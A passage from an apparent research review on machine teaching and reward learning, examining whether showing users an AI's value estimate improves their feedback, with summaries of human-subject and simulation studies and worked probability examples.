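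Seeing the learner's full policy cut the number of demonstrations the teacher needed by about 70 percent. Seeing a single well-chosen test drive per demonstration achieved roughly 70 percent of that reduction, so samples of behaviour may be a fair substitute for the full policy. Zayanov and colleagues report that in earlier tests in this environment, SCOT's prepared lessons did no better than random demonstrations.

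Observing the learner can also slow teaching. The fourth teacher pooled all the drives it had seen, as if the learner had not changed in between, and ended up slower than the teacher that saw nothing. It did well for its first six demonstrations, but then its estimate of the learner went out of date, like the stale display in the brevity example.

Kamalaruban and colleagues found another case in which observing the learner can make teaching worse. One of their teachers doesn't know the update rule, so it regularly tests the learner and then demonstrates whatever the learner does worst, measured in lost reward. This usually worked much better than random demonstrations. But in one task, the carpool lane was good to drive in unless police were present, and the learner could only add up separate scores for lanes and police, so it could not represent the exception. The teacher kept demonstrating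 the same road, and the learner made no progress on it and did worse overall than with random demonstrations. A person who sees the value estimate could make the same mistake, because the estimate shows an error without showing whether the learner can correct it.

### Teachers that cannot be swayed

All these savings were shown for ideal teachers. Devidze and colleagues note that machine teaching typically assumes the teacher has perfect knowledge of the learner and the task. Chen and colleagues' teacher is given the exact target rectangle, and the driving teachers can look up the true reward of every road. A user who has never thought about how much they value brevity has no such target to compare with a displayed estimate of 7.7.

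The ideal teacher also has to do an enormous amount of computation. Finding the best adaptive lesson for $N$ hypotheses generally means solving a system of about $N \cdot 2^N$ equations. That is 22,528 equations for the eleven thresholds, and a 39-digit number for 120 rules like those in Aboody and colleagues' simulation. Chen and colleagues use shortcuts for this reason, and people would need much rougher ones. The savings are therefore better read as upper limits on what a display could achieve than as forecasts for the human teachers that Huang and colleagues and others have studied.

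Finally, the ideal teacher's target stays the same whatever it sees. If it uses extra information correctly, its teaching can't get worse, because it can always give the lesson it would have given without that information. Human overseers can't be sure the same is true of them, because seeing the AI's value estimate might change their view of what they want.

This also explains why Chen and colleagues' adaptive teacher never biases its learner, although its feedback depends on the learner's state. It uses the learner's guess only to decide which cell to label, and the label always follows the target. A user with a display could try to do the same by using the estimate to choose which drafts to rate, then rating each one by taste alone. A literal learner would interpret those ratings correctly, because its formula already takes the draft as given. This is difficult because the user has to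 forget the estimate between choosing a draft and judging it.

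## Whether people teach better when they can see the estimate

The expected efficiency gains from machine teaching depend on the teacher reading the learner's state correctly and knowing how to respond. People may misread a display, ignore it, or react in ways that don't help the learner. A few experiments have compared people who could see some version of a learner's estimate with people who couldn't, or compared different displays. Most of the learners were robots or characters in simple games.

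### A learner that predicts where each object goes

Huang and colleagues ran the closest test. Their learner observes a person sorting objects into bins and shows which bin it predicts the person will use. Before testing people, they ran simulations to find out when such predictions should help.

Their simulated teacher knows how the learner updates its belief, but not what the learner believed at the start or which features it can take into account. Every prediction is therefore a clue. If $b$ is one belief the learner might hold and $x$ is the bin it indicates, the teacher computes:

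$$P(b \mid x) \propto P(x \mid b)\,P(b)$$

Here the teacher again uses Bayes' rule, this time to infer the learner's belief. Suppose the teacher thinks the learner is ten times more likely to have no preference among three bins than to strongly prefer the nearest one. A learner with no preference would predict the nearest bin a third of the time, and a biased one perhaps 95 percent of the time. Each prediction of the nearest bin then multiplies the odds of bias by 2.85. After three such predictions, assuming the learner has learned nothing in the meantime, the teacher puts the chance of bias at about 70 percent and can start choosing objects that belong in other bins.

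In the simulations, seeing predictions helped teachers teach better only when the learner started with the wrong belief. The other simulated learners could not represent the right rule, so no examples could have taught it to them. But teachers who saw no predictions greatly overestimated what these learners had learned, while most teachers who saw predictions did not.

Huang and colleagues also noticed that predictions could have made one of their simpler simulated teachers teach worse. If the teacher already had a perfect model of the learner, updating on redundant predictions would have made that model less accurate. To prevent this, they had the teacher ignore any prediction that matched its expectations.

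They then recruited 87 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to teach a virtual learner. Two rings of objects surrounded three bins. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Participants passed a quiz on these rules and then taught the learner with as few examples as they could. When they clicked on an object, the software moved it to the correct bin. Everyone taught the task twice, first without seeing the learner's predictions and then with them. In the second round, the learner's avatar moved towards the bin it predicted before the software moved the object.

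The researchers gave different participants different learners. One strongly preferred the nearest bin, so it was right about the inner ring and wrong about much of the outer one. Another had no initial preference. A third ignored shape, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. The score was the probability the learner assigned to the correct bin, averaged over all objects.

| Learner | Effect of predictions on its final score | Effect on the teacher's estimate of what it knew |
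|---|---|---|
| Prefers the nearest bin | Higher | No significant change |
| Has no preference | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| Ignores shape | Lower | More accurate for the outer-ring rule |

Seeing the predictions raised the score only for the learner with a specific error that its teacher had no reason to expect. People who saw this learner choose the wrong bin for outer-ring objects demonstrated more of those objects. For the learner that had no preference, seeing the predictions helped people understand what it had learned but didn't help it learn more. This fits the theory, in which seeing a learner's state reduces the number of examples needed only if it changes what the teacher shows.

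People also gave more outer-ring examples to the learner that ignored shape, and they taught it for longer. Its score probably fell because these examples contradicted the nearest-bin rule, which it could have learned. Kamalaruban and colleagues' simulated teacher made much the same mistake when it repeatedly demonstrated an exception that its learner could not represent. But the participants found out that their learner was failing, and an overseer deciding whether to rely on a system may value that knowledge more than a slightly better score.

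For some participants, the avatar's speed showed how confident the learner was; for others, the avatar moved at a constant speed. Showing confidence made no significant difference to the learner's final score, the number of examples or the kind of objects people chose. People who saw a constant speed found it easier to decide when to stop, but they tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule. Perhaps they assumed the learner was equally sure of every prediction.

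### When teachers misread the display

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 students and a PR2, a research robot with a movable head. They used only the learner that preferred the nearest bin. When a student picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted. The researchers didn't tell the students what this meant, because they wanted to know whether people would understand it naturally.

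Nine of them did. The other eight thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. When the robot used gaze, it learned more from the nine, and they demonstrated more outer-ring objects. Neither was true of the other eight. Almost nobody noticed that the robot moved its head more slowly when it was less confident.

The eight who misunderstood the gaze still reported that it helped them tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching. A display can therefore make people feel better informed without improving their teaching. A developer who asked users only whether they found a display helpful could miss this.

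In both experiments, everyone taught without predictions first. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had already seen the predictions would have carried what they learned about the robot into the round without them. This order means practice could explain some of the improvement, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The people who taught the learner with no preference and the eight students who misread the gaze had just as much practice, and neither group's learners improved. However, the nine students who understood the gaze may have been more attentive than the other eight, and so more likely to improve on a second attempt anyway.

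The online experiment's statistics may also make the differences look more certain than they are. The test of final scores has 1,925 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of observations treated as independent, but 87 people teaching twice produce only 174 final scores. The researchers may have counted each step of every lesson separately.

The predictions could also do little to bias people's feedback. Participants in the online experiment chose which object to demonstrate, but the software always put it in the correct bin, so the predictions could affect which example the learner received but not its label. By contrast, a user who presses thumbs-down because the displayed estimate looks too high is changing the label. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a display can help people choose examples, but it does not show whether people can see an estimate and still give unbiased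 ratings.

### Explaining what the robots are trying to do

In the scout game by Yuan and colleagues, people supply the labels by accepting or rejecting the routes the robots propose. All the robots used the same teacher-aware learning algorithm, but what they told participants varied by group. The analysis covered 135 students in three groups of 45.

| Group | What accompanied each route | Robots' estimate compared with the true values | User's knowledge of the robots' estimate |
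|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | A sentence naming the scout and its route | 0.2 | Did not improve during the game |
| Brief explanation | The goal the route served, such as saving time | 0.4 | Improved |
| Full explanation | Also what the route would sacrifice, and how the robots' values were changing | 0.5 | Improved, and was the most accurate from halfway through |

The numbers are Kendall rank correlations, which compare two rankings pair by pair. The value is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The game's four goals make six pairs. Ignoring ties, the robots put about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order with proposals only, 70 percent with brief explanations and 75 percent with full ones. So explanations corrected the order of less than one pair out of six on average. The gap appeared in the first quarter of the game and lasted until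 the end.

Users with full explanations understood the robots' estimate better than those with brief ones, but the robots' scores did not differ significantly. Yuan and colleagues suggest that users with full explanations may have had no attention to spare, since they also had to read a map and follow three robots. Alternatively, they may not have needed the extra knowledge to teach well, because with only eight possible responses in each round, a rough idea of the robots' values may be enough to find the best one.

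The study is weaker support for showing the value estimate than it first appears. The full explanation, which described how the estimate was changing, added little or nothing to what the robots learned. Most of the benefit came with a short sentence, such as one that placed a route "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". That sentence is a hint that the estimate favours saving time, but it also describes the route. Without it, the user sees only a coloured line across a partly hidden map. With it, a user who cares about time can tell that the route is fast and accept it without knowing anything about the robots' estimate.

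Researchers could test these explanations by giving some users a neutral description of how each route serves all four goals, and giving others only the robots' current weights. If the descriptions worked as well as the brief explanations, developers could get the benefit by helping teachers understand their options, without revealing the estimate. In the brevity example, they would tell the user that a draft is two sentences long and leaves out the caveats, but would not show the 7.7.

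The group that saw only proposals still had some evidence of the robots' current estimate, because the routes reflected it. But these users' guesses about the estimate did not improve during the game, so behaviour alone conveyed it poorly. In Zayanov and colleagues' driving simulation, by contrast, samples of behaviour gave an ideal teacher most of the benefit of seeing the learner's full policy. People may not infer as much from behaviour as an algorithm can.

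Two features of the design could have affected the results. After every second set of proposals, the researchers asked all the users to estimate the robots' values, which may have made them think more about the robots' beliefs. The researchers also removed 13 people with unusually high or low results, seven of them from the full-explanation group.

### Showing where the learner is uncertain

A learner can also show a teacher where it needs help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied how people train a virtual agent called Sophie to bake a cake. Their 18 participants could only send rewards and punishments, which the agent treated as feedback on what it had just done. But 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. That isn't a step in any good recipe, so these rewards were probably hints about what to pick up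 next. People also gave rewards more often as training went on, and some said they had realised their feedback was working. So people were already adapting their feedback to their idea of the learner, even without a display designed to inform them.

For a later version, the researchers added a separate button for hints and had Sophie look at the objects it might use before acting. The more actions seemed equally good, the longer it looked around. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, reports that people who saw this gaze gave more hints when Sophie had many options and fewer when it had few, compared with people who saw no gaze, so more of their help came when Sophie could use it. But MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, notes that the agent paused for longer when it was less certain. This gave people more time to offer a hint at those moments,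 which may explain part of the effect.

Thomaz also tested a physical robot, Leonardo, which had to learn the names of three buttons and then switch them all on. For nine people, the robot looked at the button it thought they were pointing at and shrugged when it was confused. For another nine, it gave these cues only when asked. The first group took 105 seconds on average and the second took 176, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The second group compensated by testing the robot more often, asking it to point to a button 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times in the first group.

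When there was at most one error, the two groups took about the same time (90 seconds with the cues and 82 without). When there were two or more, the averages were 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. This second comparison is less reliable because the cues may have affected how many errors occurred, and so which people it includes. Still, the pattern resembles the one in Huang and colleagues' experiment, where seeing the learner's predictions improved its score only when it had a mistake to correct. Leonardo's cues, however, showed what it had heard and seen, which is much easier to check than what an AI has inferred about someone's values.

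### When teachers work on the display

A display of uncertainty can also distract teachers from the task. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues asked people to train an agent to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The agent learned with TAMER, an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues later found to be vulnerable to state-dependent feedback. The analysis covered 51 trainers, who could return as often as they liked for a week. Some saw only the game, while others also saw a bar chart of either the agent's uncertainty about its moves or the number of lines it had cleared in each game.

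| Chart | Trainers | Feedback compared with no chart | Lines cleared by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 645 |
| Past performance | 16 | 165% more | 1,242 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback, and the uncertainty chart increased it more. Yet the agents trained with that chart cleared the fewest lines, though the differences were not significant and may be due to chance. Li and colleagues think the trainers focused on whatever the chart measured. In support of this, people who saw the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a much wider range of positions, including some that seem to offer little to learn. The trainers in that group who gave more focused feedback had better agents.

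The way the chart measured uncertainty made this easy to do. It used the distances $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ from the current position to the three most similar positions that had already received feedback:

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

Suppose these distances are 10, 12 and 14, so that $U$ is 11.2. If the trainer presses either key, the current position joins the list at distance zero, and the three distances become 0, 10 and 12. $U$ then falls to 4.8, and the bar shortens by the same amount whether the trainer's verdict was right or wrong.

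A chart of a Bayesian learner's actual confidence would be harder to move with arbitrary presses, but a user who wanted to could still raise the displayed confidence most quickly by agreeing with the assistant. Feedback that agrees with the learner usually makes it more confident, whether or not the learner is right, as when the user in the brevity example copied the assistant's predictions.

This danger did not arise in Huang and colleagues' online experiment, where the software supplied the labels. Li and colleagues' trainers chose both when to give feedback and what it should be, but the performance chart counted lines cleared, so it pointed them towards the real goal. Tetris has a built-in score, whereas a system that is still inferring someone's values has no independent measure of how well it serves them. It could only report its performance by its own estimate, which may be wrong.

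### Showing what the feedback changed

A developer can show the teacher what their feedback did and let them undo it, instead of showing an estimate before they give feedback. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. The researchers told participants how many points each colour was worth. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked what it should have done differently. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched all the corrections so far.

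In a control group where every update from these corrections took effect automatically, only 65 percent of updates raised the agent's average score across 18 boards. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some watched them on the board they had just corrected, others on a random board, and others on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

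When an update failed to raise the average score, people who saw the board with the largest difference correctly kept the old policy 72.7 percent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. An update can fix the mistake someone pointed out but make the agent worse elsewhere, and a replay of the corrected board shows only the fix. Yet people who saw that replay agreed more strongly that it helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

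The final agents also scored higher on average with the board that showed the largest difference (9.77) than with random boards (9.02) or automatic updates (8.11). Part of the gap with the control group must come from having a choice, because people in that group could not reject a bad update.

Solomon and colleagues found the most revealing board by using the true scoring rule, which a real value learner doesn't have. A developer could instead pick situations where the old and new policies behave most differently, without knowing which behaviour is better. This would probably still reveal many harmful changes, but it might also draw attention to differences that don't matter to the user.

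This kind of display has an advantage for a literal learner because the teacher can correct the agent's behaviour without seeing any number, then use the comparison only to accept or reject the result. The corrections aren't completely blind, since what people see after one round may influence what they do in the next. But a user who noticed the brevity estimate overshoot from 7.7 to 2.9 could restore an earlier version instead of pressing thumbs-up to push the estimate back.

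### Small tasks, assigned objectives and honest displays

All these tasks were small enough for a person to understand what the learner was getting wrong. Huang and colleagues' learner had three bins to choose from, and the robot scouts weighed four goals. A teacher can learn a good deal about a sorting rule by glancing at a bin, but would learn much less that way about an assistant whose idea of a good answer depends on the topic, the user and hundreds of other features. Larger tasks would make a display more valuable, because teachers would be worse at guessing what the learner believes, but also harder to read. Yuan and colleagues' users may already have found the display hard to read with four goals and three robots.

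The researchers also decided what the learner ought to learn. Participants learned a sorting rule or a recipe, received points for coloured balls, or had the relative importance of each goal on the screen throughout the game. This let the researchers measure how close the learner came to the right answer. It also protected participants from one of the main risks of a display, because someone who has just passed a quiz on the right answer is unlikely to adopt the learner's wrong one, whereas a user with less settled views might.

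Finally, the displays were mostly accurate. The predictions and explanations came from what the learner had actually computed, and even the crude Tetris chart measured what it was designed to measure. But displays can influence teachers even when they reflect no actual learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined 20 papers on people teaching robots, including several in which the robot learned nothing from the session. Scripted movements and gaze were enough to make people change their demonstrations, exaggerate their actions and adjust their timing. So a change in how people teach doesn't prove that a display gave them accurate information.

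Dallas and colleagues also report that teachers tended to give repetitive demonstrations when robots learned only after the teaching ended, and that adding questions or feedback during teaching improved the results. Some of these changes gave both the robot and the teacher new information, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from teachers seeing the robot's progress.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) includes a user study designed to isolate what a teacher gains from an explanation. A robot arm requests a corrective demonstration in one of three ways: it gives no further information, it first acts out what it has learned so far, or it explains which feature it is unsure how to value. The researchers made sure the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tests whether people can use a correct explanation, but not what happens when a robot asks for help with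 the wrong feature.

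## What happens when the learner misjudges how it is being taught

A display of the AI's value estimate, if it works, makes teachers more pedagogic. A literal learner does not allow for this change. A teacher-aware learner does, but it wrongly assumes the same change in teachers who ignore the display or never open it. Developers can't be sure how every teacher will behave, so they need to know which mistake does more harm.

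### Doing a task and showing someone how

People demonstrate a task differently when they mean to teach it, even without a display. In the first experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They asked the other group to show a partner where it was, and paid them according to how well the partner did. Some routes pointed clearly to one goal, while others could at first have led to either of two. For each of the two goals where the route mattered, people who were showing took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task.

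The second experiment was closer to reward learning. A yellow tile ended each round and earned points, and white tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or cost two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe, and they earned points for their own moves. The researchers told each participant in the showing group that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

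| Average across 58 people | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing took detours through the safe colours and often walked back and forth between them. They earned as many points as the others, because extra steps didn't lose them any points. Where every step takes time or effort, people might take fewer detours.

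Such detours can help even a literal learner. If stepping on an orange tile lost two points, someone who only wanted points would avoid orange, so every unnecessary step on it is further evidence that it is safe. Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are only trying to earn reward. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing than from people who were doing.

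### Why one mismatch is worse in theory

Milli and Dragan rank all four pairings of teacher and learner. Let $H_0$ be a literal teacher and $H_1$ a pedagogic one, and let $R_0$ be a literal learner and $R_1$ a teacher-aware one. $U(H, R)$ is the payoff they share, which could be the accuracy of the learner's inference or the reward it goes on to earn. From the worst pair to the best, the ranking is:

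$$U(H_0, R_1) \le U(H_0, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_0) \le U(H_1, R_1)$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. The literal learner is the best possible response to a literal teacher, so a teacher-aware learner can't do better with that teacher.
2. The pedagogic teacher chooses feedback to help a literal learner, so that learner does at least as well as it would with a literal teacher.
3. The teacher-aware learner is the best possible response to a pedagogic teacher, so a literal learner can't do better with that teacher.

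The matched literal pair, $U(H_0, R_0)$, does no better than a literal learner with a pedagogic teacher and no worse than a teacher-aware learner with a literal teacher. The proof holds for any task, and the pedagogic teacher can be far from perfect, as long as its teaching doesn't make things worse for the literal learner.

In the block-building game by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, suppose one person in five wants shape A, the rest want shape B, and the robot knows these odds. The table shows how many people get the shape they want if everyone plays without errors.

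| | Literal robot | Teacher-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic people | 80% | 100% |
| Literal people | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds B, which suits four people in five. The teacher-aware robot takes a block at the side as a request for A. But half of the literal people who want B also put their block at the side, without meaning anything by it, so the teacher-aware robot builds them the wrong shape.

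Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a teacher-aware robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In this example, people who want A can get it only from the teacher-aware robot. That robot disappoints literal people more often, but someone who got the wrong shape could put their block on top next time. An overseer might reasonably prefer a learner that makes more mistakes if people can correct them.

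### Demonstrations from people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested their ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, for which Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people. Each learner started with equal odds on the eight reward functions, updated its belief after every step and finally guessed the most probable one. The literal learner assumed that people were trying to earn points, with some errors. The teacher-aware learner assumed that people also valued each step for what it taught:

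$$r'_t = r_t + \kappa\,\left(b_{t+1}(r) - b_t(r)\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of points earned at step $t$, $b_t(r)$ is the probability a literal learner assigns to the true reward function before that step, and $\kappa$ sets how much the person cares about teaching.

As the theorem predicts, the teacher-aware learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were showing how to do it. But with people who were showing, the literal learner was also slightly more accurate than the teacher-aware learner, though not significantly. Under the theorem, the teacher-aware learner should have been more accurate there, and it was with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. The real people must therefore have been teaching differently from the model.

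Perhaps some of the people asked to demonstrate the task were not really teaching. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of them, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught as the pedagogic model assumes, the teacher-aware learner's accuracy fell to 90 percent, but the literal learner's hardly changed.

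They also tried a model in which each person sometimes acts literally and sometimes pedagogically. The best single figure for the group was an even split, and with it the teacher-aware learner was right 97 percent of the time. With a separate figure for each person, its accuracy fell to 90 percent again, because people varied so much.

Even at 90 percent, the teacher-aware learner still beat the literal one in these simulations. A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour therefore explains only part of that learner's poor results with real people. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal learner performs better when they do. These results are a good reason to be cautious about teacher-aware learners, but they come from one small grid task and one model of teaching.

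### Better predictions can give worse inferences

Giving the learner a better model of people does not necessarily fix the problem. When Milli and Dragan gave the teacher-aware learner the mixed model, the learner inferred people's rewards no more accurately, even though the mixed model predicted their steps far better than either pure model.

They prove that a model can even predict people better and infer their goals worse. Here is their example with invented labels. An assistant wants to tell users who like short answers from users who like long ones, and it has nine reactions to short answers:

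| | Thumbs-up | No reaction | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like short answers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who like long answers | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 swaps two of them, so that users who like long answers fail to react two thirds of the time and give a thumbs-down one third of the time. Model 1 therefore predicts better, and the nine reactions are four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

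Under both models, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down identifies the user for certain, so only the three missing reactions matter for inference. If the assistant starts with even odds, Model 1 gives each type of user a probability of 1/2 whenever there is no reaction. Model 2 gives 2/3 to users who like long answers. The probability that each model assigns to the correct type in all three cases is:

$$\text{Model 1: } \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.125 \qquad \text{Model 2: } \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.148$$

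Model 2 does better here partly by luck. Six of the nine reactions came from users who like long answers, so even odds were a poor starting point, and Model 2's mistake happens to compensate. If the assistant started with odds of two to one, Model 1 would score 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128. But if both models are imperfect, a better predictor can be worse at inference even when the starting odds are right. It may correctly predict many details of behaviour that are irrelevant to the objective and still be wrong about the few that are relevant.

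A developer who models how people react to a display should therefore assign some people a known objective, as Ho and colleagues did, and check whether the learner recovers it. This tests the model better than measuring how well it predicts button presses alone.

### Reading too much into a thumbs-down

The brevity example shows how a teacher-aware learner can go wrong. Suppose the assistant again assumes that users react to its displayed estimate and never press the wrong button. In fact, this user has never opened the settings page. The user's taste is 9, but about one short answer in ten still disappoints them, including the first.

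The assistant takes the thumbs-down to mean that 7.7 is too high, so it permanently rules out 9. The next rating will probably be a thumbs-up, which will make the assistant certain that the taste is 6. A literal assistant would have lowered its probability for 9 from 0.70 to 0.30, and three thumbs-ups would then have raised it to 0.74.

Other blind users get worse results. The teacher-aware assistant becomes certain of some value after one or two ratings, and the table shows how often it settles on each value.

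| User's true taste | Settles on 2 | Settles on 6 | Settles on 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 16% | 20% |
| 6 | 16% | 24% | 60% |
| 9 | 1% | 9% | 90% |

If the assistant expected one mistake in ten presses, that would protect the user at 9. After the unlucky thumbs-down, two thumbs-ups would raise the probability of 9 to 0.77. But it would not protect a blind user at 6, who gives a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time whatever the estimate is. While the estimate is between 6 and 9, the assistant counts each thumbs-up as evidence for 9 over 6, and each thumbs-down as equally strong evidence for 6 over 9. Since there are more thumbs-ups, further ratings eventually make it settle on 9, the wrong value. A literal assistant would settle on 6.

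A developer could avoid much of this by recording whether the estimate was on the screen and interpreting ratings literally when it was not. The problem would remain for users who were shown the estimate but ignored it.

### Language models that keep reading between the lines

Language models can make a similar mistake. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2025 build block structures from written instructions. Some instructions left out a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks". The natural guess is that the missing detail matches the previous structure. One speaker left out a detail only when this guess was right, while the other left out details in 12 instructions and the guess was right in only 4 of them. The models learned the correct structure after each attempt, so they could find out which speaker to trust.

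In a second version, the models could ask about the missing detail. They gained 10 points for a correct structure and lost 10 for a wrong one and 5 for each question. With the reliable speaker, guessing was best because it earned 10 points, while asking earned 5. With the unreliable speaker, guessing lost 3.3 points on average, so asking every time was better.

| Model | Natural guesses, reliable speaker | Natural guesses, unreliable speaker | Questions to reliable speaker | Questions to unreliable speaker |
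|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 11.75 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 |

None of the models adapted its questions much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly everything. Yet both had reported less confidence with the unreliable speaker in the first version, so they detected the unreliability but did not act on it. People did adapt. The 40 who asked any questions did so for 37.1 percent of the unreliable speaker's instructions and 27.5 percent of the reliable speaker's, even though they got no answers.

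These models were following instructions, not inferring a reward function, and newer models may do better. But the result is a reason not to rely on a language model to work out for itself whether a user's thumbs-down was a deliberate signal.

### When trying to teach makes things worse

Milli and Dragan suggest helping people become better teachers instead of making robots more sophisticated. Showing the teacher a literal learner's value estimate would do this. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that this is safe, though it seems to. The second step of its proof assumes that the teacher's efforts help the literal learner, and showing the estimate can make that assumption false.

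For example, the user who overshot with a stale display pushed a literal assistant towards a value four points from the truth. The opposite mismatch is a blind user at 6 whose assistant wrongly assumes they are reacting to 7.7. If that assistant allows for occasional mistakes, it settles on 9, only three points from the truth. The literal assistant does worse here, which reverses the theorem's ranking. But with a live display, a literal assistant settles on the right value, so the theorem is a better argument for live displays than for stale ones.

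Teachers can also fail a literal learner by expecting too much of it. *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024) simulated listeners that learned words for colours and shapes from a speaker describing one picture among several. Some speakers assumed the listener was literal, while others used fewer words because they assumed it could work out what they had left unsaid.

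| Listener | Accuracy after explicit speaker | Accuracy after concise speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80.7% | 79.1% |
| Reasons about the speaker | 84.8% | 83.2% |

The literal listener did worst with the concise speaker. Milli and Dragan's ranking does not cover this pair, because the concise speaker was not trying to help a literal listener. Even the more sophisticated listener learned better from explicit language. Displaying the value estimate would not prevent this problem, because it shows what the learner believes but not how it interprets feedback. A developer could also tell users how it interprets feedback, for example with a note that the assistant takes every rating at face value.

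Ho and colleagues' demonstrators also saw no estimate of the learner's belief. They knew only that their partner would start out ignorant, while the pedagogic model in Milli and Dragan's test tracks the learner's belief after every step. People may have departed from the model partly because they could not track that belief. If so, showing it to them could bring them closer to the model, and a teacher-aware learner might do better than it did in the test. But it could equally make people react in ways that neither model covers. Researchers could test this by repeating the coloured-tile experiment, showing half of the demonstrators the learner's current belief, and comparing how well both kinds of learner do.

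### Other mistakes about people

Learners can misjudge people in many ways besides mistaking how they teach. The reassuring bound on such errors from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* is, in full:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

$\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred reward parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's true behaviour and the behaviour the learner assumes. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed behaviour predicts the true behaviour. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption that both behaviours change smoothly with the reward. The same paper proves that without this assumption, a tiny error in the learner's model of the person can cause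 an enormous error in the inferred reward, although the proof relies on a contrived case where the person departs from the model on exactly the actions the learner observed.

The divergence also helps explain why reading too much into feedback is dangerous. If a person does something to which the learner assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This happens when a blind user at 6 gives a thumbs-up to an assistant that assigns probability only to thumbs-down at 7.7. In the reverse case, a user at 6 always presses thumbs-down at 7.7 and a literal assistant assigns this a 40 percent probability, so the divergence is only about 0.92. A literal model spreads probability across more of the things people might do, so it gives fewer of them a very low probability.

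Real data were similarly encouraging. Ten people flew a simulated spacecraft, and many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the pilots from near-perfect flying towards how they actually flew, the learner's estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a correct model of human behaviour can help a learner a great deal. Wrongly assuming that people follow the Boltzmann model did far more damage than the irrational behaviour itself. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both will conclude that the two rewards are nearly equal. But the correct model in these simulations specified the person's exact type of irrationality. Milli and Dragan's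 results concern the more usual case in which the developer has to guess.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the standard models of behaviour are not robust if the learner is wrong about how much people discount future rewards, or about how actions change the world. The 2022 bound seems to tolerate both mistakes better, but it assumes that the data identify a single reward function, and it measures the average distance from that function. The 2024 proofs concern whether the learned reward function is still guaranteed to lead to the right behaviour.

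People may also be finding out what they want while they give feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. If an observer knows only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, it can learn which option is best by assuming that the latest choice was the right one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much the person values the other options. The observer can recover those values if the person's choices come to follow the Boltzmann model, because then how often they choose each option reveals its value.

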